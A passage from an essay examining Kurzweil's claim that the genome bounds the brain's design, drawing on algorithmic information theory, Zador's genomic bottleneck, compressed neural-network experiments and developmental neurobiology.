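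| What one counts | Millions of bytes | Lines of code at 25 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, 3.1 billion base pairs | 775 | 31 million |
| Best lossless compression as of 2024 | 539 | 22 million |
| DNA under some constraint (13%) | 93 | 3.7 million |
| DNA that selection now preserves (8.2%) | 63 | 2.5 million |
| Kurzweil's figure | 50 | 2 million |
| DNA that passes the strict test (3.53%) | 25 | 1 million |

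So 50 million bytes is a reasonable guess at the amount of useful DNA. The estimates could be too low, because DNA that became important recently is hard to detect. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports more than 267,000 binding sites for gene-regulating proteins that are constrained in primates but not across other mammals. The estimates could also be too high, because selection often tolerates several bases at the same position, which then holds less than 2 bits.

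Halving the total for the brain is another guess. Most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, and most of those are active in other organs too, so biologists cannot assign a particular half of the genome to the brain. A cautious version of the argument would use the whole total, which only doubles the estimate. The last step, converting bytes to lines of code, also compares compressed data with plain text. A line of code may well take 25 bytes as plain text, but code often compresses to a quarter of its length or less. If the 25 million bytes are already free of redundancy, they correspond to at least 4 million ordinary lines.

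None of this weakens Kurzweil's main point much. He was arguing against estimates in the trillions of lines, and by his method even the whole uncompressed genome comes to only 31 million, about 30,000 times fewer than one trillion. The more doubtful assumption is that a byte of DNA can do the same work as a byte of code.

### Algorithmic information

Kurzweil told Myers that his own argument was based on information theory. It needs the branch called algorithmic information, or Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov, a Russian mathematician who proposed it in the 1960s. The algorithmic information in a string x, written K(x; A), is the length of the shortest program that makes machine A print x and stop. A string of a million 1s has very little, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has about a million bits, because no much shorter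 program will print it.

Some strings look like coin tosses and still have a short program. This one, in the language Python, has fewer than 80 characters:

```
r = 1
for t in range(10**6):
    print(r >> t & 1, end="")
    r ^= 2*r | 4*r
```

The program keeps a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and starts with a single 1 among endless 0s. It then makes a new row from the old one, over and over. If a cell or its right neighbor was 1, the cell's new value is the opposite of its left neighbor's old value. Otherwise its new value is the same as its left neighbor's old value. The first five rows are:

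```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The program prints only the middle cell of each row, so its output begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who drew attention to this rule in the 1980s, called it Rule 30. The middle digits pass many standard tests for randomness, and an ordinary compressor can't shorten them, but their algorithmic information is tiny. Changing the 6 in the program to a 9 would produce a billion digits without lengthening the program.

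No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given string. Finding it would require running every shorter candidate, and Turing showed that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will ever stop. A compressor therefore gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. Someone might yet find a way to compress the whole genome to 50 million bytes, though 30 years of attempts make this unlikely.

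Algorithmic information also depends on the machine. The short program works because the computer already has a Python interpreter, which itself takes several hundred thousand lines of code. A machine without one would need the interpreter as well. In general,

K(x; A) ≤ K(x; B) + c,

where c is the length of a program that makes machine A behave like machine B. The constant c is the same for every x, so mathematicians who study ever longer strings can ignore it. For a single object such as a brain, c could be larger than everything else.

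Silva and colleagues note that a person's genome can be compressed to about 4 million bytes if the recipient already has another human genome as a reference. Two people's genomes are so similar that the file needs to record only the differences. Szewczyk and Rahmann fit two human genomes into 35.6 million bytes this way, less than Kurzweil allowed for one. But nobody could read the file without the reference, so most of the information is in the machine that decodes it.

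The genome also needs a machine to read it, and that machine is a living cell.

### Does development add information?

Myers objected that the genome is only "a seed of information that initiates a process." He argued that the activities and interactions that follow add information, so the genome's size puts no upper limit on the complexity of the result.

This objection is wrong about interaction in general. The cells in Rule 30 interact with their neighbors a trillion times over a million rows, and the result looks far more complicated than the rule. But the algorithmic information in the digits never exceeds the length of the program, because anyone with the program can reproduce them. The same would be true of interacting proteins in an embryo if the genome and the laws of chemistry determined everything they did. Information can increase only if more enters from outside. In a growing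 brain, this added information comes from chance, the cell and its surroundings, and experience.

Suppose the program tossed a coin before each row and changed one cell whenever the coin came up heads. Reproducing a particular run would require a record of all million tosses, but a programmer could produce another run of the same kind by adding one line that calls a random number generator. Chance also affects growing neurons, and identical twins do not have identical brains. Myers adds that the genome does not specify the differences between pyramidal neurons. If those differences arise by chance, though, a brain with other chance differences of the same kind should work about as well. A designer would then need to know only how much variation to allow, while someone copying a particular brain would need to know the actual differences.

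The cell and its surroundings contribute information that is much the same for everyone. DNA does nothing by itself. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that even a gene codes for a protein only under the right conditions in and around the cell. In the inequality, the egg and the womb are part of the machine, so their contribution belongs to c, which Kurzweil left out of his calculation.

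Nobody has measured this constant. The genome already encodes the proteins that make up much of the cell's machinery, so they shouldn't be counted again. What remains is mainly the egg's initial state. Suppose a description listed the amounts of 20,000 kinds of molecule in each of 100 regions of the egg, at 10 bits per amount. It would take 20 million bits, or 2.5 million bytes, a small addition to Kurzweil's 50 million. These numbers are only illustrative, and a more exacting description could be far longer, but it is hard to see how describing one egg would take trillions of lines.

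Chemistry is a bigger problem for converting the genome's size into lines of code. In an egg, physics makes the proteins fold and bind, but a computer would need a program to work out how every protein folds and what it binds to. The basic laws are short, so this need not add much code, but it would add an enormous amount of computation. An engineer could avoid most of the chemistry by writing a program that does the brain's work in some other way. Nobody knows how long that program would be, because a byte of DNA doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bytes of computer code.

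The genome doesn't limit how much information a brain gains from experience. If the Rule 30 program also printed whatever a user typed, its output could contain a whole library, however short the program. Kurzweil accepted this for knowledge and memories. In his post for The NESS, Novella emphasized that a brain also needs sensory input to organize itself. That input adds information too, but much of it is generic. Children learn to see in both deserts and cities, so the visual system seems to need the ordinary regularities of a visible world more than any particular scene, and an engineer could supply those regularities with a pair of cameras.

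Myers is therefore right about a grown brain, which contains far more information than its genome. Kurzweil's limit can still apply to the brain's inborn design if he adds what the egg and its surroundings contribute and leaves out what the brain gets from experience.

### Transistors and instincts

Myers also compared inferring the brain's complexity from the size of the genome to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word take little information to create. That conclusion would be wrong because software comes from outside the chip, and its length has nothing to do with the number of transistors.

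This reply works well against anyone who uses the genome to estimate how much an adult knows, but less well against Kurzweil's claim about the inborn design, which corresponds to the chip. The chip's plans do limit its complexity. A factory can make a chip with billions of transistors from the plans and the factory's own equipment, and the plans can be fairly short if many of the circuits repeat.

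The comparison also wrongly assumes that animals start life with no software. *A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Zador (2019), emphasizes that they have some from the start. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and young raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The burrows must therefore differ mainly because of the genome, so its size limits some of an animal's software as well as its hardware.

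Zador argues that most animal behavior is of this kind. A child would have to ask a question every second for about a year to get as many labeled examples as some image-recognition systems need, and many animals have to fend for themselves long before that. He grants that humans are an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other species. So the genome probably limits a smaller share of a human's abilities than of a spider's, and Kurzweil wanted to reproduce human abilities.

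### Listing the connections

If animals inherit so much of their behavior, the genome must determine much of their wiring. For a very small nervous system, the genome could encode each connection individually. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302 × 302 entries, or about 91,000 bits at one bit each. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough to store the table 2,000 times.

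Zador does the same sum for the human brain, which he takes to have 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. To name one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list therefore needs

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times the 6 billion bits in the genome. (Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly high on his own figures.) A more economical list would ignore the order of each neuron's 1,000 targets and get by with about 28 bits per synapse, but it would still be more than 400,000 times too long. Recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits per entry.

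Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Since a list of every connection cannot fit in the genome, the genome must contain rules for wiring instead. These can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. A brain is much less regular than a grid, but the neocortex also seems to repeat similar circuits, with variations, for tasks as different as seeing and hearing.

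The genome is too small to specify each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections, so evolution could not have relied on a design that needed every connection to be exactly right at birth. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn the brain's principles, because it means they can ignore many details of the newborn brain's wiring, although it doesn't show which ones.

Zador also suggests that the bottleneck makes brains better. A network with many adjustable connections can overfit, memorizing its examples and then failing on new ones. A small genome forces evolution to find general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. As evidence that the limit may be useful, he notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so the human genome could have been much bigger. This is weak evidence, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA probably does nothing,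 and useless DNA would not give evolution more room for wiring rules. The lungfish does show that raw genome size is a poor guide to a brain's complexity.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador's argument shows that short rules must exist, but not that they can produce anything as specific as an instinct. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether they can, using artificial neural networks, whose abilities lie in the strengths of their connections, or weights. A small network, the "genome," generated the weights of a much larger one.

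Each neuron in the large network has a label made of 0s and 1s, loosely like the chemical tags that help growing neurons find their partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the whole large network. In the main experiment, on handwritten digits, each label had 10 bits, and small networks with a total of 1,973 adjustable numbers generated nearly all of the large network's 636,010.

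To find a good genome, the researchers trained the large network on its task for a while, then trained the small network to imitate the resulting weights. They used the small network's imperfect imitation as the starting point for the next round, and repeated this 500 times. They were looking for a genome G that kept down the sum

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀ is the error of the large network before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size counts against accuracy. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

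| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small color photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary network fully trained from random weights. Before training, such a network gets about 10 percent right on either task, the same as guessing. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy fell to the same level, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights as well as their typical sizes.

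The method worked on video games too. In BeamRider, a shooting game, a network of 3.3 million weights played almost as well from the first episode as a trained one, even when compressed about 3,500-fold. For HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that has to learn to run, the main results used only 4.9-fold compression, on a network with 6,092 adjustable numbers.

When trained further on the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher level of performance than networks with random initial weights but improved along the same curve. The bottleneck had given them inborn ability without making them learn faster.

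Zador's idea that a bottleneck favors general rules got mixed support. A network that started from a genome evolved for digits learned pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. But a genome for the color photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as the uncompressed weights did, even though it had 92 times fewer numbers. In HalfCheetah, ordinary training often produced animals that slid along on their backs, while animals controlled by the compressed networks ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50 percent.

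These experiments make the genomic bottleneck much less mysterious by showing that a small set of numbers can encode a specific ability, which can be present before any learning. They do not show that a human brain's wiring can be compressed in the same way. The list of a brain's connections is 600,000 times too long for its genome, while the largest compression in these experiments was a few thousandfold. Artificial networks also have many weights they don't need, and engineers can often delete 90 percent of them with little loss. On the other hand, the labels in this scheme grow very slowly, from 10 bits for a thousand neurons to 37 bits for 10¹¹, so a small genome could in principle generate wiring for a very large network, though it is unknown whether that wiring could do what a brain does.

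*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version of this scheme, in which the genome gives a range of likely values for each weight and the actual value is drawn at random from it. This is closer to biology, where neurons with the same genome grow differently. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck to the rules by which connections change during learning, so a network inherits mainly a way to learn.

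Kurzweil claims that the brain repeats a few modules. Novella replied, in The NESS, that one cannot describe a module and then say "repeat 1 billion times," because each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain. In the most relevant later experiment, reported in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks out of identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons. The networks had to remember a stream of 0s and 1s and answer questions about the last few digits, for example whether the number of 1s was odd. Each time a network succeeded, the researchers added another copy of the module and asked about a longer stretch, up to 40 digits.

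Earlier work had found that the connections between modules could not be copied along with the modules, which supports Novella. But a small generating network could produce all the connections between modules, and it hardly had to grow as the tasks got harder. With modules of 80 neurons and a stretch of 40 digits, direct training has to set more than 240,000 of these connections individually. The generated connections were also more similar from module to module, and in networks with small modules they were more robust to random disturbance. So the connections between repeated modules can all differ and still have a short description, as Kurzweil assumed when he wrote of redundancy in the connections. The task favors this result, however, because remembering 40 digits is much like remembering 39, while recognizing a face and planning a journey probably have less in common.

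### Finding, understanding and running a short program

Even if Kurzweil is right that the brain's inborn design would fit in 25 million bytes, someone still has to find that design. There are about 10 to the power of 60 million different files of that length, and almost all of them are useless. Evolution found a working one by trying, in Zador's words, "countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years."

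A short description can be harder to find than a long one. An ordinary network learned the handwritten digits in about 20 passes through the training examples. To find the compressed version, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network for the equivalent of about 83 passes, and also trained the small networks at every round. For the photographs they used 5,000 passes. They also adjusted the genome directly to imitate what the trained network had learned, which evolution can't do and which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Reverse engineers have the advantage of being able to study brains that already work. How far this narrows the search depends on how much one can learn by examining a brain, which can't be inferred from the size of the genome.

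A program can also be short without being easy to understand. Anyone can learn Rule 30 in a minute, but mathematicians have not proved whether its middle column contains 0s and 1s equally often in the long run. Similarly, a person could read all 1,973 numbers that generate the digit network in an afternoon without learning how to recognize a 7. Compression does sometimes make a network easier to understand. When Shuvaev and colleagues looked for patterns in the weights, the compressed network's patterns resembled the simple stripe detectors that biologists know from animal vision, while the ordinary network's looked more like templates for particular digits. If the brain's design was compressed in a similar way, its principles may be simpler than its wiring suggests, although the experiments have shown this only for a network that reads digits.

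Finally, a short program can take a very long time to run. To print a million digits, the Rule 30 program has to fill in about 10¹² cells, and nobody knows a shortcut. Changing one character makes it print a billion digits, but it then has to fill in about 10¹⁸ cells. An embryo computes through chemistry, in billions of cells at once, and still needs months to grow a brain. If a computer had to simulate this chemistry, the shortest program for making a brain might also be the slowest, and an engineer would accept a program a thousand times longer that skipped the embryo.

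## Recipe or blueprint: how genes and development build a brain

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain something more like instructions for growing them. Biologists often express this by calling the genome a recipe rather than a blueprint. The British zoologist Richard Dawkins gave the comparison its best-known form in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), restating a dispute from the seventeenth century. Preformationists believed that an egg or a sperm contained a tiny complete body that only had to grow. Their opponents believed that the body's parts appear gradually out of something simpler, a view called epigenesis.

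A blueprint, in Dawkins's sense, is a description whose parts correspond one to one to parts of the finished object. A recipe is a set of steps whose result depends on the process and its surroundings, and its words correspond to steps in the process, if to anything. DNA is a one-dimensional string and a body is not, but that alone doesn't rule out a blueprint. Dawkins imagines pushing a skewer through a cake in neat rows and recording what is at its tip every millimeter. The record would be one long string of text, but it would still be a blueprint because a reader could look up the position of every currant.

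Three questions help to tell the two kinds of encoding apart.

| | House plan | Cake recipe | Genome, for a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each part of the code match a part of the product? | Yes | No | No, except that genes match proteins |
| Can someone work out the code from the product? | Yes, by measuring the house | No, only a recipe that gives a similar cake | No, only rules that give similar wiring |
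| Does a small change in the code stay local? | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

The blueprint comparison does hold for proteins. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, call each gene "a kind of blueprint" for its protein, because the order of links in the DNA gives the order of links in the protein. Mayer (2011), in *Development is epigenetic*, notes that the Hox genes, which affect the body's layout from front to back, lie along the chromosome in the same order as the regions they affect. But the genes don't resemble those regions, and no gene for the left eye sits a scaled distance from a gene for the right eye.

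Every neuron contains a copy of the genome, so a laboratory can read the DNA from a scrap of brain tissue. Whether anyone could work out the genome from the brain's structure is a separate question. Cognizant, a technology company, describes an attempt at something similar, called CONGA. Researchers trained a model that grows connections by local rules until it reproduced data on the mouse brain's wiring, then compared the model's internal variables with the activity of real genes. Even a perfect match to the wiring would leave the brain's actual developmental rules uncertain, since different rules can produce the same wiring.

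Dawkins points out that baking a cake at 450 degrees instead of 350 changes every part of it. No word of the recipe corresponds to a particular crumb, but changing one word reliably changes the cake. Geneticists can therefore speak of a gene "for" blue eyes without believing that the gene contains a description of an eye. In 2001, researchers linked the gene FOXP2 to speech. A mutation in it can cause a speech disorder, and for a while some people hoped for a grammar gene. But according to Pioneer Works' *Myth of the Genetic Blueprint*, the gene's protein probably regulates hundreds of other genes, and mice without it have deformed brains and lungs so weak that most die within a month.

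### From gradients to synapses

Almost every cell in an embryo has the same genes, so cells become different by using different ones. Chemical gradients start much of this. In the future spinal cord, cells along one edge release a protein called Sonic hedgehog, which thins out with distance. In a simple model, the concentration at a distance of x cells is

C(x) = C₀e^(−x/λ),

where C₀ is the concentration at the source and λ measures how far the protein spreads. Suppose that C₀ is 100 and λ is 20 cells, and that one gene switches on where the concentration is above 50 and another where it is above 10. The first gene will be on in the nearest 14 cells and the second in the nearest 46, so two switches produce three kinds of cell. Neither 14 nor 46 appears anywhere in the DNA. If a mutation doubles the output of the source, both boundaries move outward by another 14 cells.

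Chance also helps determine what a cell becomes. Many neighboring cells signal to each other through a protein called Notch, and each inhibits the other from becoming a certain type. A small random difference between them grows until one cell is of type A and the other of type B. Hassan and Hiesinger (2015), in *Beyond Molecular Codes*, use this to show that a random process can have a reliable result. Genes ensure that there will be one cell of each type, and chance, with no input from experience, determines which is which.

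These early differences later help to guide axons, the long fibers through which neurons send signals. *Constructive connectomics* (2022) proposes that cell division lays out the routes. When a cell divides, its daughters inherit much of its pattern of gene activity, so closely related cells resemble each other. They also usually end up near each other. The family tree of cells therefore produces gradients of gene activity across the brain, which growing axons can follow. The proposal is a computer model, but it shows how a few inherited rules might replace a list of every axon's destination.

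The classic evidence that axons follow chemical cues comes from the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry. In the 1940s he cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs, which can regrow them, and turned the eyes upside down. When sight returned, the animals struck downward at food above them and upward at food below, and they never learned to correct the mistake. The axons had evidently grown back to their original targets in the brain, although the connections were now useless. Sperry concluded that axons and their targets carry matching chemical labels, an idea he called chemoaffinity.

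In 1995 biologists identified some of the labels. Cells in the target area carry proteins called ephrins, in amounts that rise from one end of the area to the other. Axons from different parts of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, carry different amounts of a receptor that makes them turn away from ephrins. Axons with the most receptor stop at the end with the least ephrin, and axons with less receptor stop where there is more, so a single gradient can sort thousands of axons along one dimension.

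An experiment on mice in 2000 showed that these labels are relative, so where an axon ends up depends on how much receptor it has compared with the axons around it. Researchers gave extra receptor to about half the neurons that connect the retina to the brain, which were scattered among unaltered ones. The altered axons formed a complete map of the retina at one end of the target, and the unaltered axons formed a second map, squeezed into the other end. Their own labels were unchanged, but they ended up in new places because their neighbors had changed. Genes fix the gradients and how axons respond to them, while chance affects exactly where each axon ends. In Sperry's animals, experience could do little to alter the result.

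Hassan and Hiesinger argue that specifying a true address system would take about as much information as the wiring diagram itself, because every neuron would need exactly the right combination of labels at exactly the right moment. They also cite a child born without a right hemisphere who had nearly normal vision. With fixed addresses, the axons that should have gone to that hemisphere would have had no target, but they formed a map in the left hemisphere, alongside the usual one.

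Fruit flies offer the most surprising example of a molecule that looked like part of an address code. Their gene Dscam1 has three variable segments, with 12, 48 and 33 alternatives. A cell uses one alternative for each segment, so it can make

12 × 48 × 33 = 19,008

versions of the part of the protein that sticks out of the cell. Biologists first thought that so many versions might tell neurons where to connect. In fact each neuron makes a small set more or less at random, and all its branches carry that set. When two branches with matching sets touch, they separate, so a neuron's branches spread out instead of clumping together. If each neuron makes 20 versions, only about one pair of neurons in 50 will share even one, and branches of different neurons can cross freely. Hassan and Hiesinger compare this to garage door openers with random codes, which work as long as your neighbor's opener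 has a different one.

Genes supply the alternatives and the rule that matching branches separate, but each neuron gets a random set of those alternatives. There would be no point in copying a particular fly's sets, since any others would almost certainly work as well.

Axons are not very selective about which cells they connect to once they arrive. Neurons that reach the wrong area usually form synapses there, and a neuron grown with no other partners will form synapses with itself. Much of the wiring's precision must therefore come from bringing the right cells together. Hassan and Hiesinger describe a model of the fly's visual system in which three simple rules are enough to guide about 5,000 growing axon tips to their partners with almost no errors.

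Activity then refines the connections, at first without input from the outside world. Before the retina can respond to light, waves of spontaneous firing sweep across it. Carla Shatz and her colleagues discovered these waves in ferrets. In monkeys they occur before birth. Neighboring cells in one eye fire together, but the two eyes fire at different times. Synapses whose inputs fire together grow stronger, so axons from the two eyes separate into layers in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. When researchers silenced one eye with a drug, axons from the other took over much of its territory. Chance determines when and where each wave starts, but the layers always form. Hassan and Hiesinger therefore count the process as genetically encoded, even though it depends on activity.

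Young brains also make many more synapses than they keep. In the human cortex, the density of synapses peaks in early childhood and falls by a third or more before adulthood. This pruning is clear in muscles, where several axons connect to each fiber at first and compete until only one is left. Genes determine how many axons remain, but not which one. When researchers in Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard mapped the nerve connections to a small ear muscle in mice, they found different wiring on the left and right sides of the same animal.

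Experience affects which connections in the cortex survive. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of a kitten closed for its first few months. When they opened it, the eye was healthy, but few cells in the visual cortex responded to it. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. In his post for The NESS, Novella adds that the systems that control movement need practice against gravity. The genome provides the rules for changing connections and sets the period when those rules are most active, and experience provides the rest. Learning continues this way throughout life, and by adulthood what a person has learned no longer resembles anything in the genome.

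Before learning begins, gradients, repulsion and waves readily produce maps, layers and repeated modules. But as Shuvaev and colleagues point out, such rules do not usually produce networks that can carry out complex computations, and they do not explain a rat's inborn fear of the smell of foxes. Their compressed networks show that a small genome could encode such abilities, but do not model axon growth. Nobody has yet traced a complex instinct in a mammal from genes through wiring to behavior.

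### Myers's data and program

Myers had this kind of process in mind when he wrote in 2010, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." In his view, the program is ontogeny, the whole course of an organism's development. The genome contains molecular tools, along with regulatory DNA that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the program emerges when these interact.

One of his examples, RHEB, is a protein that helps control cell growth. It has 184 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. RHEB activates a group of proteins called MTORC1, which speeds up protein production when a cell has enough nutrients, and inhibits a related group, MTORC2. His other example, FABP7, has 132 amino acids and is active in radial glia, cells that produce neurons and guide them into place. Studies of mice that lacked certain Notch receptors showed that cells make FABP7 when they receive Notch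 signals. In both cases the effect depends on other proteins, often in other cells.

Myers reckoned that Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes, which made the idea look absurd. That figure is unfairly low. At three base pairs for each amino acid, the protein needs 552 base pairs, or 138 bytes. If Kurzweil's total is read as an estimate of the DNA that matters, it would count a working gene at nearly its full length. But we could not work out what RHEB does from 138 bytes either.

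The distinction between data and program is also less firm than Myers suggested. The text of a Python program is data to the interpreter that runs it. Classifying the genome as data doesn't settle how complicated development is, because that depends on what the genome and the rest of the cell contain together. His examples do show that a gene's effect depends on its context. A programmer who tried to grow a brain from DNA would need to know what every relevant protein does in every kind of cell at every stage.

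Myers still thought the genome mattered. In *Give that fish a hand* (Freethought Blogs, 2013), he wrote that there is "no blueprint," but that biologists can understand genomic information if they also study how cells signal to one another.

### Hiesinger and the search for shortcuts

Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, went further in his 2021 book *The Self-Assembling Brain*. The publisher's summary gives his conclusion as "The self-assembling brain knows no shortcuts." At each step of growth, the products of some genes change which genes the cell uses next. A step may be possible only once, and only after all the earlier ones. So although the genome contains enough information to make a brain, given time and energy, nobody can calculate the final wiring from it without going through the steps.

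In an interview for TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), he criticized AI researchers who say that a genome of about a gigabyte is too small to matter, so learning must do everything. He replied that growth can produce "much much more information" than the genome contains. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* takes the opposite view, that no object can be more complex than the program and data that define it, and concludes that complete wiring maps must be hugely redundant.

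As with Rule 30, growth by fixed rules alone adds no information, but chance does. The full map of an individual brain is therefore less redundant than the opposing argument implies. However, Hiesinger's case against shortcuts is about time and doesn't depend on the claim about information.

His evidence comes from simple systems such as the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and all others die or stay dead. With the right starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, and it follows that no general method can tell whether any given pattern will die out.

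But this rules out only a method that works for every pattern. A small pattern called the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can predict without simulation that on an otherwise empty grid it will be a million cells away after four million steps. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the pattern, so the power of the Game of Life does not show that brain development has none. Hassan and Hiesinger's own three rules for the fly's visual system can be used to predict much of its wiring without simulating proteins.

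Reverse engineers can also study fully grown brains. They need to study how a brain develops only if they want to know something they can't learn from a grown one.

Hiesinger's conclusion about AI is more limited than his slogan. He saw no limit to what conventional methods could achieve on particular tasks, and he admitted that nobody had yet shown a grown network doing something that ordinary deep learning could not. He thought "human-level" was a confused idea because intelligence has no single scale. He claimed only that a *human* kind of intelligence needs information whose only known source is growth. Since then, large language models have absorbed a great deal of information about human thought from text, without growing. They may lack much that a child has, but training on text has turned out to be another way to supply some of that information.

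### A generative model, or one resource among many

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, and Nick Cheney, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, think "recipe" is right but too vague. They compare the genome with part of a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that produces new examples of things it has learned about. One half of the network, the encoder, squeezes each training picture, say of a horse, into a short list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, expands the numbers into a picture. For each number the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the network draws a value at random:

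z = μ + σε,

where ε is random noise. Because z varies, the decoder produces horses that are all different but all recognizable.

In this comparison, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the short list of numbers, and development is the decoder. The comparison fits several facts that a blueprint does not. Most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, and most variants affect several traits, yet breeders can change one trait while leaving others much the same. Similarly, in some networks that generate faces, no single number controls age or glasses, but a user can adjust one without the other by changing a combination of numbers. The comparison also fits random variation, although Mitchell and Cheney note that in an embryo this variation arises during decoding, from molecular noise. In one of Mitchell's experiments with flies, a mutation sometimes stopped certain neurons from connecting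 to their usual muscles.

The comparison with an autoencoder is weakest on the point most relevant to the genome's size. The few numbers that stand for a horse are useless without the decoder, which holds most of what the network has learned about horses. If the genome is only the short list of numbers, most of the information about how to build a body should be in the cell. Mitchell and Cheney answer that an embryo keeps building new decoders as it grows, largely from the genome, and that the parents' genomes directed how the proteins in the egg were made. This is plausible, but it means that the genome acts as the short list and also supplies much of the information for the decoders, which no autoencoder's short list does. They also accept that the genome and egg together might be the better candidate for the generative model.

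Developmental systems theorists object to giving the genome the main role in development. Susan Oyama, a psychologist and philosopher whose book *The Ontogeny of Information* is the best-known statement of the view, treats the genome as one of many resources that an organism inherits, along with the cell, its surroundings and sometimes a culture. In some reptiles, the temperature of the eggs determines the sex of the young, as a gene does in mammals. It therefore seems arbitrary to say that the gene carries information while the temperature only triggers development.

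The theorists are right that both make a difference, but one can explain more than the other. In 2001 a cow gave birth to a gaur, a wild Asian ox, after researchers had put the nucleus of a gaur's skin cell into a cow's egg. Such experiments work only between close relatives, so the egg has to be suitable. But almost all the inherited difference between the two species was in the nucleus.

Alan Rodrigues and Amy Shyer of Rockefeller University want biologists to stop comparing life with machines altogether. They found that the pattern of follicles in a chick's skin comes from forces between stiffer and more fluid clumps of cells, with no earlier pattern of genes or proteins to mark where the follicles will form. This is good evidence that physical forces can create some of the body's structure without genes specifying the position of each part. It does not show that development is impossible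 to calculate, since engineers routinely calculate forces in materials.

One can write the common ground among most of these views as

B = D(g, s, e, r),

where B is a particular brain, D is the process of development, g is the genome, s is the starting state of the egg, e is everything the surroundings and experience supply, and r is chance. Mitchell and Cheney give g a special role, and Oyama does not. But nobody among them thinks that g determines B by itself.

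### Myers's prediction after AlphaFold

Myers also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get "a complete description of all of its functions," and that experimenters would still lack a complete quantitative account of every protein involved in the brain's development and function.

He was right on both counts, but predicting how proteins fold, which he called an essential first step, went better than his tone suggested. In late 2020, AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. A later version, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, other proteins and small molecules.

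A protein's shape is still far from a complete description of it. RHEB's full name, "Ras homolog enriched in brain," illustrates this. Researchers could tell from its sequence that it resembled Ras, a known molecular switch, so a computer could have worked out that much in 2010. They learned that RHEB was enriched in the brain by measuring tissue, and found its opposite effects on two groups of proteins through further experiments. The protein's shape would not reveal what happens to a growing neuron when the switch is on.

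Genome models of 2025 and 2026, such as AlphaGenome and Evo 2, address some of this missing context. They learn from enormous amounts of DNA, and biologists use them to predict what a change in the sequence will do. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) explains why such predictions are hard. Human DNA has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, stretches of DNA that help switch on genes. Some lie millions of base pairs from the genes they affect, and most work only with a particular mixture of proteins. A brain grows through changes in cell types during development. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the magazine that AlphaGenome would be useful, but that data on these changes, and on all the body's cell types, are missing.

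Quanta Magazine also argues that the genome can't be a program because it doesn't produce the same outcome in every situation. That is a poor reason, since any program that takes input behaves differently when the input changes. The lack of data is the more serious obstacle.

Myers also set a very demanding test. Biologists have no complete description of all the functions of any human protein, even after decades of experiments, so a computer's failure to produce one is weak evidence of what computers can't do. AlphaFold also shows how a shortcut can work. A protein reaches its shape through an enormous number of tiny movements, but AlphaFold predicts the shape without simulating them, having learned from well over 100,000 shapes that experimenters had already measured. Nobody has a comparable collection of genomes matched with complete maps of the brains that grew from them, so the same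 approach won't soon work for brains. Still, AlphaFold shows that studying finished products can sometimes replace simulating the process that made them.

### With DNA alone, or with a brain to study

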